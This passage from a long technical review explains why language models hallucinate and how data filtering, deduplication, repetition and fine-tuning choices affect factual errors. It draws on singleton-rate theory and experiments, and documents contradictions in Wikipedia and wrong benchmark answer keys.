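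Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, there are 10^8 training examples and δ = 0. The lower limit is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18.0%. The upper limit is 0.2 − 0.0005 + 0.0013, or about 20.1%. With other amounts of data and the same singleton rate, the limits are:

| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate if δ = 0 | Highest error rate of the constructed algorithm |
|---|---|---|
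| 10^6 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10^8 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10^10 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The lower limit applies to every model with δ = 0, but the upper limit applies only to the constructed algorithm, which memorises every answer in its training data and picks a date at random for everybody else. A real model can also get dates in its training data wrong, as in Calderon and colleagues' recall tests, so its error rate could be well above 20%.

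More data makes the estimate more precise but lowers the error rate only if it also lowers the singleton rate, which may fall slowly. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many long-tailed distributions, a constant fraction of entities appear exactly once however large the dataset becomes. Each new batch of text repeats some old singletons and adds new ones. Singletons' share of all mentions can still fall, because well-known entities accumulate mentions faster.

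### Why training makes δ small

The birthday calculation assumed that δ was zero. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small because pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x).

Suppose 70% of the training distribution lies above the threshold, but the model puts only 60% of its own output there. Multiplying the probability of everything above the threshold by 1.56, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1, raises the model's share to 70% and lowers its loss. In general, the slope of the loss at a multiplier of 1 is δ in size, so whenever δ isn't zero, a small adjustment would reduce the loss. A model that has reached a minimum, and is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, must therefore have δ = 0.

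This argument is persuasive, but it doesn't show how real networks behave, because it uses the loss on the whole source, whereas developers minimise the loss on a finite sample. A model that only memorised its sample could have a low training loss and a large δ.

As evidence, Kalai and colleagues cite a chart from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which shows that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. Kalai and Vempala had used the same chart in 2024, but cautioned that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration. That kind may be intractable to measure, because a model can word each statement in so many ways. δ is easier to check, since an auditor only has to compare the share of the training text and the share of the model's own text to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold.

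A model can have a small δ and still be inaccurate. If it gave every possible response the same probability, δ would be zero and almost all of its output would be wrong.

### Guessable answers and unusual questions

The theorem assumes that all possible answers to a question are equally likely. That is nearly true of birthdays but not of a stranger's native language, which a model can often guess from the person's name. If the likeliest answer is right 60% of the time, a model that always chooses it will be wrong about 40% of the people it has never seen, instead of nearly all of them. With a missing mass of 20%, the error rate is then about 8%. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that a model may hallucinate less about the lunches of people who eat the same thing every day.

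The other doubtful assumption is that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it does not hold. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", an unusual question that resembles a much more common one about a pound of feathers and a pound of something else.

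Error rates could also be lower, depending on what users ask. Suppose private individuals account for 25% of the birthday mentions in a source, and 80% of those mentions concern people missing from the training data. The data cover everyone else, so the missing mass is 20%. The model lacks the answers to 4% of users' questions if 5% of the questions are about private individuals, and to 40% if half are. The singleton rate therefore measures gaps in query coverage only if users ask about each type of fact in roughly the same proportion as it appears in the source. A curator with records of real questions should weight each type of fact by how often people ask about it.

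### How copies distort the estimate

Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent draws. This is a particular problem when using the singleton rate to measure a curated corpus, because curators deliberately add and remove copies.

In the newspaper example, a curator could copy the notices for Cy, Di and Ed once each. The sample would then have 13 notices and no singletons, so the estimated missing mass would be zero. But the archive hasn't changed, so the next notice from it is as likely as before to be about somebody new. Paraphrases have the same effect as copies if one counts statements. If one counts exact wordings, each paraphrase looks like a new fact, and the estimate goes up.

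Removing duplicates distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. If the curator keeps one notice for each of the five people, every notice is a singleton and the estimate is 100%. Kalai and Vempala mention that developers work hard to remove duplicates from training corpora, so a high singleton rate in a finished corpus may reflect deduplication more than any lack of knowledge.

The estimate is meaningful only if the curator samples the data before removing or adding copies, and counts each statement once per independent appearance. Forty websites that reprint one press release are closer to one independent appearance than to forty.

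Copying singletons adds no new birthdays to the training data, but it could still change what a model does. Training on the 13 notices encourages a model to give Cy, Di and Ed more probability than the archive justifies and to leave less for people it hasn't seen. The model would then hallucinate less often, but only by becoming less well calibrated to the archive, which the theorem allows. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns have studied experimentally how singletons, calibration and hallucination are related.

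### A lookup table that never errs

A lookup table that responds "I don't know" to every question it doesn't contain is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' theorem, because its δ, the theorem's measure of miscalibration, is large.

Suppose the table contains every birthday in the training data, the missing mass is 20%, and people in the source always give a date when asked. All of the table's responses are above the threshold, because it gives each of them with certainty. For the 20% of questions about people who aren't in the table, the source gives a date to which the table assigns a probability of zero. So 100% of the table's output is above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source's, and δ is 20%. Subtracting this from a singleton rate of about 20% leaves about zero, so the theorem permits an error rate of zero.

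The table answers 80% of the questions and gets all of them right, which would suit many users, but it would be a terrible base model. Pretraining penalises a model by −log p̂(x) for each text x, which is infinite if the model gave the text zero probability. A base model predicts better if it spreads some probability over the possible dates, but then it sometimes generates a wrong one.

The theorem therefore limits calibrated base models but leaves open what developers can do after pretraining. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". They think post-training can reduce hallucination, with some loss of calibration. However, Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring models by accuracy alone encourages them to guess.

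Clean data don't stop a base model from guessing, because accurate text written by people who know the answers contains few examples of anyone declining to answer. Kalai and Vempala remark that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training data contain no examples of this. Kalai and colleagues construct an algorithm that does abstain, but only as often as abstentions appear in its training data.

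### What a learner has to know in advance

All these results concern calibrated models, so they leave open whether another kind of learner could use truthful data to avoid hallucination. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) shows that truthful data alone are not enough, even for a learner that only has to choose between two models.

In the main example, the possible statements are the points on a line from 0 to 1. One model generates random points from the left half, and the other from the right half. In one possible world, every point in the left half is true, but only a large, finite number of scattered points in the right half are true. In the other world, the halves are swapped. The learner sees n true examples, about half from each side.

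The scattering contains far more than 2n² points, so the learner is unlikely to see any of them twice. Repeats would show which half had a finite number of truths. Without them, the examples look the same in both worlds, and there is always a case in which the learner chooses the wrong model more than a third of the time, even though the other model would make no mistakes. The chosen model is then wrong about everything, because a random point in its half has no chance of landing on one of the scattered truths.

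Wu and colleagues find that a learner can do better if, like a real developer, it isn't limited to choosing between two fixed models. It can avoid hallucination by repeating its training examples, but then it can't answer any question they don't cover. To produce as much information as the source without hallucinating, it needs to know something in advance about which sets of statements could be true.

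They measure this knowledge using the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest group of statements for which every combination of true and false is possible. For example, suppose people may vote once they reach a certain age, but the learner doesn't know which age. The statements are "people aged 16 may vote", "people aged 17 may vote" and so on. The dimension is 1 because, for any two ages, the younger people can't be allowed to vote if the older ones aren't. A learner can get close to the right rule from a modest number of examples.

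By contrast, the dimension for the birthdays of a million people is a million. It is at least that high because the statements that each person was born on 1 January could be true in any combination. It is no higher because any larger group of statements would include two dates for the same person, which cannot both be true. Wu and colleagues prove that a learner with a free choice of model can succeed if the dimension is finite, but that in the worst case the number of examples it needs grows with the dimension. Knowing that everyone has exactly one birthday therefore helps little, because the learner still needs roughly as many examples as there are people.

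Wu and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training is one way to give a model the knowledge it lacks. Their result means that even if a curator checks every document for accuracy, this alone doesn't enable a learner to determine how far to generalise from the documents. The curator would also have to supply information about what is false or which rules the facts follow.

### When a model goes beyond its data

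Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They replace calibration with a simpler property, innovation, which means giving nonzero probability to statements outside the training data. If all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, since every false statement is new. They also prove that a model that innovates is very likely to hallucinate. If there are at most K true statements and |U| statements outside the training data, the probability is at least 1 − K/|U|.

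If K/|U| is one in a thousand, there is a 95% chance that at least 98% of the probability the model gives to new statements goes to false ones. Spreading this probability over many statements puts most of it on false ones, because most new statements are false. Concentrating it on a few doesn't help, because the model has no information about which few to choose.

The number of training documents doesn't appear in this result. The version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem that rests on the same assumptions guarantees nothing once the corpus has more than about |U|/K documents, so it left open whether a large enough corpus could eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava show that size alone can't do this as long as the model continues to produce statements outside its data.

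That condition matters because a larger corpus may lead a model to innovate less. Das and Srivastava also prove a lower limit on innovation for calibrated models, but it is only the missing mass divided by K + 1, where K is the number of true statements. With a missing mass of 20% and a million true statements, the limit is 0.00002%. The proof shows that some error remains, but not that there is enough of it to matter.

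In small experiments, they trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews. The models predict each word from the previous one to six words. They themselves judged whether about 900 of the new texts could be reviews, and asked four large language models to do the same. The share of texts that the judges rejected closely tracked the share that were new. But a garbled review is not a false statement presented as true, so this result is weak evidence about hallucination in the usual sense. When they used 10,000 biographical records instead, every new record that the models produced was false, as one would expect of arbitrary facts.

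The theory also defines truth more narrowly than most people would. A statement counts as a fact only if the source could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. The theory also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts, which rules out inference. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation. Rules can do this too. A model that knows two people's birth dates and can subtract can correctly state the difference in their ages, even if no one has stated it before.

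## What filtering and reweighting achieve

The theorems about calibrated models assume training data without errors, and no developer of a large model has such data. Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, which contain advertising, gibberish, conspiracy theories and many copies of the same articles. Developers discard most of a crawl before training. How much this reduces hallucination depends on what the filters measure, and hardly any measure whether the text is true.

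### From a web crawl to a training corpus

A pipeline starts with a choice of sources, the largest of which is usually Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software extracts the text from each page's code, and a series of filters then removes whole pages or parts of them. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual steps as filtering by language, web address and simple properties such as length, then removing duplicates and scoring quality.

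Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five filters to a sample of Common Crawl and recorded how much text each one left. They ran the first three below separately, and the last two are whole pipelines.

| Filter | What it measures | Text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | How likely a page is to be in English, according to a classifier | 28.2% |
| Repetition | How much of a page repeats itself | 45.3% |
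| Stop words | Whether a page has at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above, plus similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, plus duplicate removal and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

Duplicate removal measures only whether the corpus already contains a text. The quality classifier is the step that sounds most like a check on accuracy. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe how it works:

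1. The developer picks a small reference set of "high-quality" text. Some teams use Wikipedia and books. DCLM uses answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, along with a collection of instructions and responses.
2. A program turns every document into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
3. A classifier learns to tell the reference documents from ordinary web pages.
4. Each web page gets a score for how much it looks like a reference document, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction.

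For an ideal classifier, the score of a document x is

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)),

where p_HQ(x) is the probability of x among the reference documents and p_LQ(x) is its probability among ordinary web pages. A page that is three times as likely in the reference set scores 0.75. Truth doesn't enter into it. A well-written life of the piano tuner with the wrong birthday would score almost exactly the same as one with the right birthday.

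The score doesn't even reliably pick out text that resembles the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected with increasing strictness. The models generally improved on a test of school science questions, but with some reference sets, strict selection left them worse at predicting the reference text than a model trained on the whole pool. This happens because text also scores higher for being unlike ordinary web pages, so the method works mainly by removing noise. They conclude that the score measures something closer to style or subject than to general quality.

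Some developers score data in several ways. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes classifiers for quality, educational level, density of knowledge and subject. A page dense with knowledge is more useful to a model than an advertisement, but a page can also be dense with false claims.

Some pretraining pipelines do check facts, but the checks tend to cover the developers' own edits. In DataOrchestra, a small model decides whether to drop, keep or clean each passage, and cleaning may include a rewrite by another model. To train the small model, Huang, Wang and colleagues had a verifier reject rewrites that lost information or invented facts. The verifier compared each rewrite with the original passage, so an error already in the original would pass.

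### Do filtered corpora make models more accurate?

At practical training budgets, filtering usually improves benchmark scores. *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports a controlled comparison of Gemma 3 models trained from scratch on 172 billion tokens, drawn either at random from three web datasets or through a filter. The models trained on filtered text scored significantly better on eight common benchmarks. However, a benchmark average is only loosely related to hallucination because it doesn't measure how often a model invents an answer when it could have abstained.

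The advantage of filtering can disappear with much more computation. Mohri and colleagues took a pool of 670 million tokens and five filtered versions of it, and trained models of different sizes on each for as long as training kept helping. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered pool. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best on the unfiltered pool. They project that the same would happen with a crawl of 240 trillion tokens at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Until then, they expect filtering to remain important.

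Junk text did surprisingly little harm. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped the larger models after enough training, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models, unlike small ones, can handle good and bad text with separate parts of the network.

False statements are a different kind of bad data because they can look just like true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model would learn that Copenhagen is the capital of France if enough documents contained that claim. They looked for web pages relevant to exam questions and used GPT-5 mini to classify whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. The ratio also exceeded ten to one in the other three subjects.

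That is reassuring about astronomy, but the check was small and covered only subjects that many people write about. The main experiments measured how well models predict text, which is weak evidence of whether they get any single fact right. A model could predict text slightly better on average and still be wrong about more people.

Some evidence suggests that filtering helps with facts in particular. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites work from the same year that measured how much information models hold about the world and related it to their factual accuracy. That work found that pruning the data can help models make better use of their limited memory. This fits Guo and Li's argument that different kinds of knowledge compete for space.

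But pruning can also remove the only page that states a fact. In Mohri and colleagues' figures, the RefinedWeb rules leave 13% of the text and the full DCLM pipeline leaves 2.1%, so the later steps keep about 16% of the text that passes those rules. If the later steps kept pages at random, a fact stated on one page would have a 16% chance of surviving, and a fact stated on ten pages an 83% chance.

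Real filters don't remove text at random, and some of what these steps remove is duplicate text, so no facts are lost with it. But the classifier gives higher scores to text that resembles popular explanations, which a parish newsletter or a list of piano tuners does not. None of these experiments measured how many rare facts filtering removed. The closest evidence comes from Ling 2.0, whose developers selected an English web subset five times as large as FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value. Training on the larger subset gave better results on knowledge benchmarks, which suggests that strict filtering can remove useful knowledge, although the developers of the two subsets also chose pages differently.

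### Faster learning or a better model

If curated data produce a better score after a fixed amount of training, the model may have learned something it could not have learned otherwise, or it may have learned the same things sooner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases in *Advancement or Acceleration?* (October 2026), calling a better final result "advancement" and a faster route to the same result "acceleration".

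Their central argument is that if the uncurated data have the same distribution as the test data, training on them to convergence already minimises the test error, so no other selection can achieve a lower final error. Curation can reduce the final error only if the training data differ from the target and the available data can correct the mismatch.

Wang and colleagues tested this with models of 160 million parameters and text from seven sources, including Wikipedia, books and computer code. They compared equal shares of each source with five methods for choosing better shares. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

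| Situation | Equal shares | Five curation methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training data match the target | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 |
| The target is a source missing from training | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 |
| So little data that small sources repeat many times | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 |

In the matched case, one method led by 3.5 points partway through training, but this advantage was gone by the end. In the other two cases, the gains lasted to the largest budget tested.

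Selecting individual examples had similar results. Wang and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text. When the target was more text of the same kind, keeping the best 60% made little difference. The most successful method averaged 17.5% on eight benchmarks, compared with 17.2% using all the data. The same method reached 31.3% when the target was worked mathematics problems. Methods that ignored the target didn't help in either case.

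Developers can check for a mismatch before paying for curation. For a single target, Wang and colleagues compute

Δ = |(target loss − training loss) for the trained model − (target loss − training loss) for a reference model|.

The reference model corrects for one set of text being harder to predict than the other. Δ was 0.016 for the matched mathematical text and 0.158 for the worked problems. As the target shifted gradually from the matched text to the worked problems, Δ and the benefit of selection rose together. A Δ near zero doesn't prove that the data match, because average losses can hide differences.

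None of these experiments measured hallucination, but the argument also applies to it. If the target is true answers to users' questions, a corpus can fail to match it by containing false statements or by covering different topics from those users ask about. Curation can reduce both mismatches and so improve a model's final accuracy. A birthday missing from the pool is also a mismatch, but no selection from the pool can correct it.

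### Repeating examples on purpose

Curators can also change how often a model sees each example. Under the singleton-rate theorem, a model can hallucinate less if it is miscalibrated, and repeating some examples is a simple way to miscalibrate it. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, which PNAS published in February 2026.

They began with film records from IMDb, each giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. To vary the singleton rate, they copied each record a random number of times and drew 10,000 training records from the enlarged collection. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x copies is x^(−γ). One record in ten has more than 10 copies when γ = 1, compared with one in a hundred when γ = 2, so a higher γ makes more of the drawn records singletons.

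The first models chose each item based only on the one before it. Such a model can start a record with one film and finish it with another film's year, because many films share a genre. Miao and Kearns counted any record that wasn't in the true set as a hallucination. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It could stay below the singleton rate because the models' miscalibration also rose.

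Miao and Kearns then repeated training records while holding the singleton rate of the original sample fixed. Repeating 312 records, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Repeating every record had no effect, since the proportions stayed the same.

For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job and employer. They measured how often the biographies that the models wrote freely were false, and how often the models incorrectly completed prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is".

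The best-known result comes from T5-Small, trained on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating a random 5% of the biographies ten times. The hallucination rate fell by about 40%, and errors on prompts ended at roughly the same level as before the repetition. Without the repetition, prompt errors would have continued to fall slowly, so the claim that accuracy does not suffer is true only relative to the model's accuracy when the repetition began.

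The timing mattered, and in opposite ways for the two types of model:

| Model type | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5 (Small and Large) | Little or no effect | Less hallucination |
| GPT-2 (Medium and Large) | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination |

Repeating examples at both stages helped neither type. T5 has one network component that processes the input and another that generates the output, while GPT-2 uses a single component for both. Most of today's chatbots have GPT-2's design, so the 8–10% reduction is a better estimate for them than the 40%. Even the lower estimate is uncertain, since all four models have fewer than a billion parameters.

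The method may also not help people who ask questions. If 5% of the biographies appear ten times each, they make up about a third of the examples the model sees. A model writing freely can then hallucinate less by writing about those people more often. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias and attribute the reduction in hallucination to the model concentrating its probability on what it has learned well. When a user asks about the piano tuner, the model cannot choose its subject. The results on prompts, where it could not choose either, showed no lasting gain.

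The experiments weaken the case for removing every duplicate. Miao and Kearns suggest that repeating singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, would work better than repeating a random sample, because a model has the least confidence in them. They haven't tested this, and they note that heavy repetition might make a model worse at learning general rules.

A low singleton rate may also limit a model's ability to make discoveries. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* reports experiments in which models proposed chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and researchers checked the proposals against results published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. However, proposing new candidates also produces errors. If half of the plausible candidates are true,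 for instance, a model choosing among them will make, on average, one false proposal for each discovery.

### Filtering the examples used after pretraining

Post-training datasets are small enough for developers to check every example, but checking that each answer is true is not enough. A true answer can still cause hallucination if the model's earlier training gave it no basis for that answer. For example, training a model to reply "1987" when asked for the birth year of someone absent from its earlier training data may teach it to give a plausible year for any other person missing from that data.

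In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model thousands of factual questions, using ten different sets of worked examples as prompts, and collected its top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced the correct answer, and grouped the rest by how reliably the model got them right. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these groups and tested it on other questions, treating wrong answers as a measure of hallucination.

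The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell. A simple formula described the pattern well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned so far. Suppose half the examples are unknown. When the model has learned all the known facts and none of the others, the formula gives 40.6%. Once it has learned everything, accuracy is down to 36.4%.

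Either stopping early or filtering out the unknown examples avoided most of the damage. Filtering helped a lot when training ran long, but it made almost no difference with early stopping, because the model hadn't yet learned the examples that the filter would have removed.

However, keeping only the facts the model knew best was a mistake. The next table shows accuracy on the full test after training on a single category.

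| Training examples | Stopped early | Trained to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

Training on the middle category taught the model to produce facts it had stored but couldn't reliably recall. This suggests fine-tuning can help with the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues later measured. It also means that a filter based on a model's existing knowledge can be too strict.

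#### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in newer open models. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on such questions peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

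To find out why learning new facts can damage old ones, researchers taught a model invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about the coded places caused almost no damage, even when there were a million of them. The damage therefore came from new facts that the model represented similarly to old ones, not from the number of new facts.

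The facts a filter would discard can sometimes stay in the data, because changes to the training method can also limit this kind of damage. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 ordinary instructions, the penalty cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. Updating only attention, the part of the network that relates words to each other, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones.

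Other researchers have also tried to avoid filtering everything. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a small number of known examples late in training reduces these hallucinations. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) first store the facts that the examples require in a set of extra weights. They then train the model on the task with those facts available, so it doesn't have to guess, and remove the extra weights afterwards. This works even if the facts are about fictional people.

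#### What happens with real instructions

Real post-training answers often mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) split 3,468 human-written answers into separate claims and tested whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, could recall each one. A claim passed if the model's answers matched it on at least two of five questions and contradicted it on no more than two. About 79% of the claims that required knowledge passed. Another model rewrote the answers without the failed claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

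They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia. UNIT-cut, in the middle row below, is an earlier method that removes claims that the base model assigns a low probability.

| Training answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Filtered by probability (UNIT-cut) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
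| Filtered by recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

These figures imply that the recall filter cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to about 2,000. It also halved the number of supported claims, because the model declined to write about half of the people. The probability filter left about 6,100 unsupported claims but barely reduced the amount of correct information or the answer rate. It may well be the better choice for a user who wants a biography.

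A controlled version of the experiment shows why the recall filter led to so much abstention. Becker and colleagues made three training sets with the same prompts and 302 refusals, varying only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge. With 100% known claims, the model abstained on 214 of the 500 people, compared with 13 at 50% and 4 at 0%. The refusals led to frequent abstention only when the other examples didn't also teach the model to state things it couldn't recall.

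Both explanations of the damage therefore seem to be right, but for different questions. Interference between similar facts explains why a model forgets facts it had learned, such as where Milan is, while the tendency to answer even without the relevant information explains why it makes up biographies of unfamiliar people.

The filter that leaves the most accurate data isn't necessarily the best one for post-training. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares filtering training answers against outside documents with filtering them by the model's own judgement of what is true. Filtering by the model's judgement left more claims that the documents didn't support, but the model trained on those answers produced more factual text when checked against the same documents.

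Filtering for correctness can still reduce the amount of training a model needs. In medicine, *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that keeping only examples whose reasoning led to the correct answer shortened training and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 52.6%. In Wang and colleagues' terms, that is closer to acceleration than to advancement. Selecting examples by difficulty instead reduced accuracy to 49.3%.

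### What heavily curated models still invent

Even carefully curated models still hallucinate. Microsoft trained phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, largely on synthetic text and strictly filtered web pages. According to its technical report of December 2024, the model sometimes invents a biography when a user asks about a plausible name. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, gives hallucination rates of 49% and 53% on a test of questions about people.

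In more recent tests by Becker and colleagues, the official assistant version of Qwen3-4B abstained on 243 of the 500 biographies, and 39.5% of the claims in the others were unsupported. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers publish their training data, abstained on 229, and 48.2% of the claims in the others were unsupported.

All of these models are small by current standards, and a small model can store fewer facts however good its data, so the choice of data alone can't explain their errors. OLMo 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released versions from successive stages of post-training. After the first stage, it abstained on only 9 people, and 69.3% of its claims about the others were unsupported. The later stages reduced that share by about 21 percentage points without changing the pretraining corpus.

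## Inaccuracies that survive curation

The filters described so far mostly select pages for their style, subject or usefulness. Even if a developer kept only reputable sources and checked every claim in them, some false statements would get through, because many errors in good sources look exactly like facts.

### How often Wikipedia contradicts itself

Wikipedia is about as well curated as a very large body of text gets. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often its statements contradict each other. They drew 700 single facts at random from the English edition of 1 November 2024. For each fact, CLAIRE, a system built on a large language model, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting statements. It flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed contradictions for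 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. If that rate holds for the whole encyclopedia, between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts conflict with another one.

This is a lower bound on contradictions, since the search can miss some, but not on false statements, because often only one of two conflicting statements is wrong. On the other hand, the method can't find an error that no other article contradicts, such as a misprinted birthday for someone who appears in only one article.

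Semnani and colleagues also collected 331 contradictions from articles that Wikipedia's editors treat as especially important. Numerical discrepancies made up 54.7% of them, and 23.0% were off by exactly one unit, often a year. In one larger discrepancy, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which would make him 34.

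One subtraction is enough to catch that mistake, but a reader can catch others only by comparing several articles. One article dated the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. A second placed the sentence on a seal from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen, and a third dated that seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

Datasets built from Wikipedia inherit its contradictions. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicts 4.0% of the answers in the question-answering dataset AmbigQA and 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in the fact-checking dataset FEVEROUS. Training a fact-checker on FEVEROUS would teach it to accept some claims that another article contradicts.

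### Errors that pass for facts

Some statements were true when they were written but are now out of date, such as the claim that Tokyo is the latest host of the Summer Olympics. The technology news site TechSpot points out that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, contains treatments that better evidence has replaced. Checking a source's reputation doesn't solve this problem. Nobody can tamper with a medical book printed in 1910, but its advice may be dangerous. A curator can attach a date to each document, but the model still has to learn which facts go out of date.

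Experts also share misconceptions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that many answer keys treat growth or depreciation at a constant percentage rate as if it were linear. Suppose a $20,000 car loses 10% of its value every year. After three years it is worth $14,580, but someone who subtracts $2,000 each year gets $14,000. A checker that looked for agreement among answer keys could find many that use the wrong method. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers even in TruthfulQA, a test designed to catch models repeating popular falsehoods.

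Omitting a qualifier can also make a claim wrong or a question unanswerable. Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test written by experts, includes a question about metal fatigue. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), the answer depends on the maximum number of loading cycles, which the question leaves out. The answer key assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that learned this answer without the assumption would be wrong whenever a user meant 1 million.

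People with the same name cause another kind of error. Wikipedia's article on the gun designer John Browning mentions a half-brother, Jonathan, born in 1859. Their father, also called Jonathan Browning, has his own article, which gives his birth year as 1805. The two dates are consistent, but a careless curator could "correct" the half-brother's birth year to the father's. Every automatic checker that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things that share a name. Wikipedia's editors make such mistakes too, since misidentified people, organisations and places account for 6.0% of the 331 contradictions.

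### Wrong answers in the answer key

Developers use question-answer sets to train models, to decide which answers to reward in post-training, and to measure whether the training worked.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using subject experts and cross-checks by several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, and many of the uncertain questions needed expertise that the reviewers lacked, so these figures don't show that most of the answers were wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports a narrower count, in which 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

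One error that Zhai and colleagues corrected concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question asked how often the second model accepts a token if both models are the same. The chance of accepting a token t is

min(1, P_target(t) / P_draft(t)),

where the two probabilities come from the checking model and the drafting model. If the models are identical, the ratio is 1, so the second model accepts every token. The answer key had a rate below 1, because different routines on a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers. Whoever wrote that answer knew the subject well enough to make a sophisticated mistake, which a general fact-checker would struggle to detect.

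The repairs raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14.4% to 52.5% on the text questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed.

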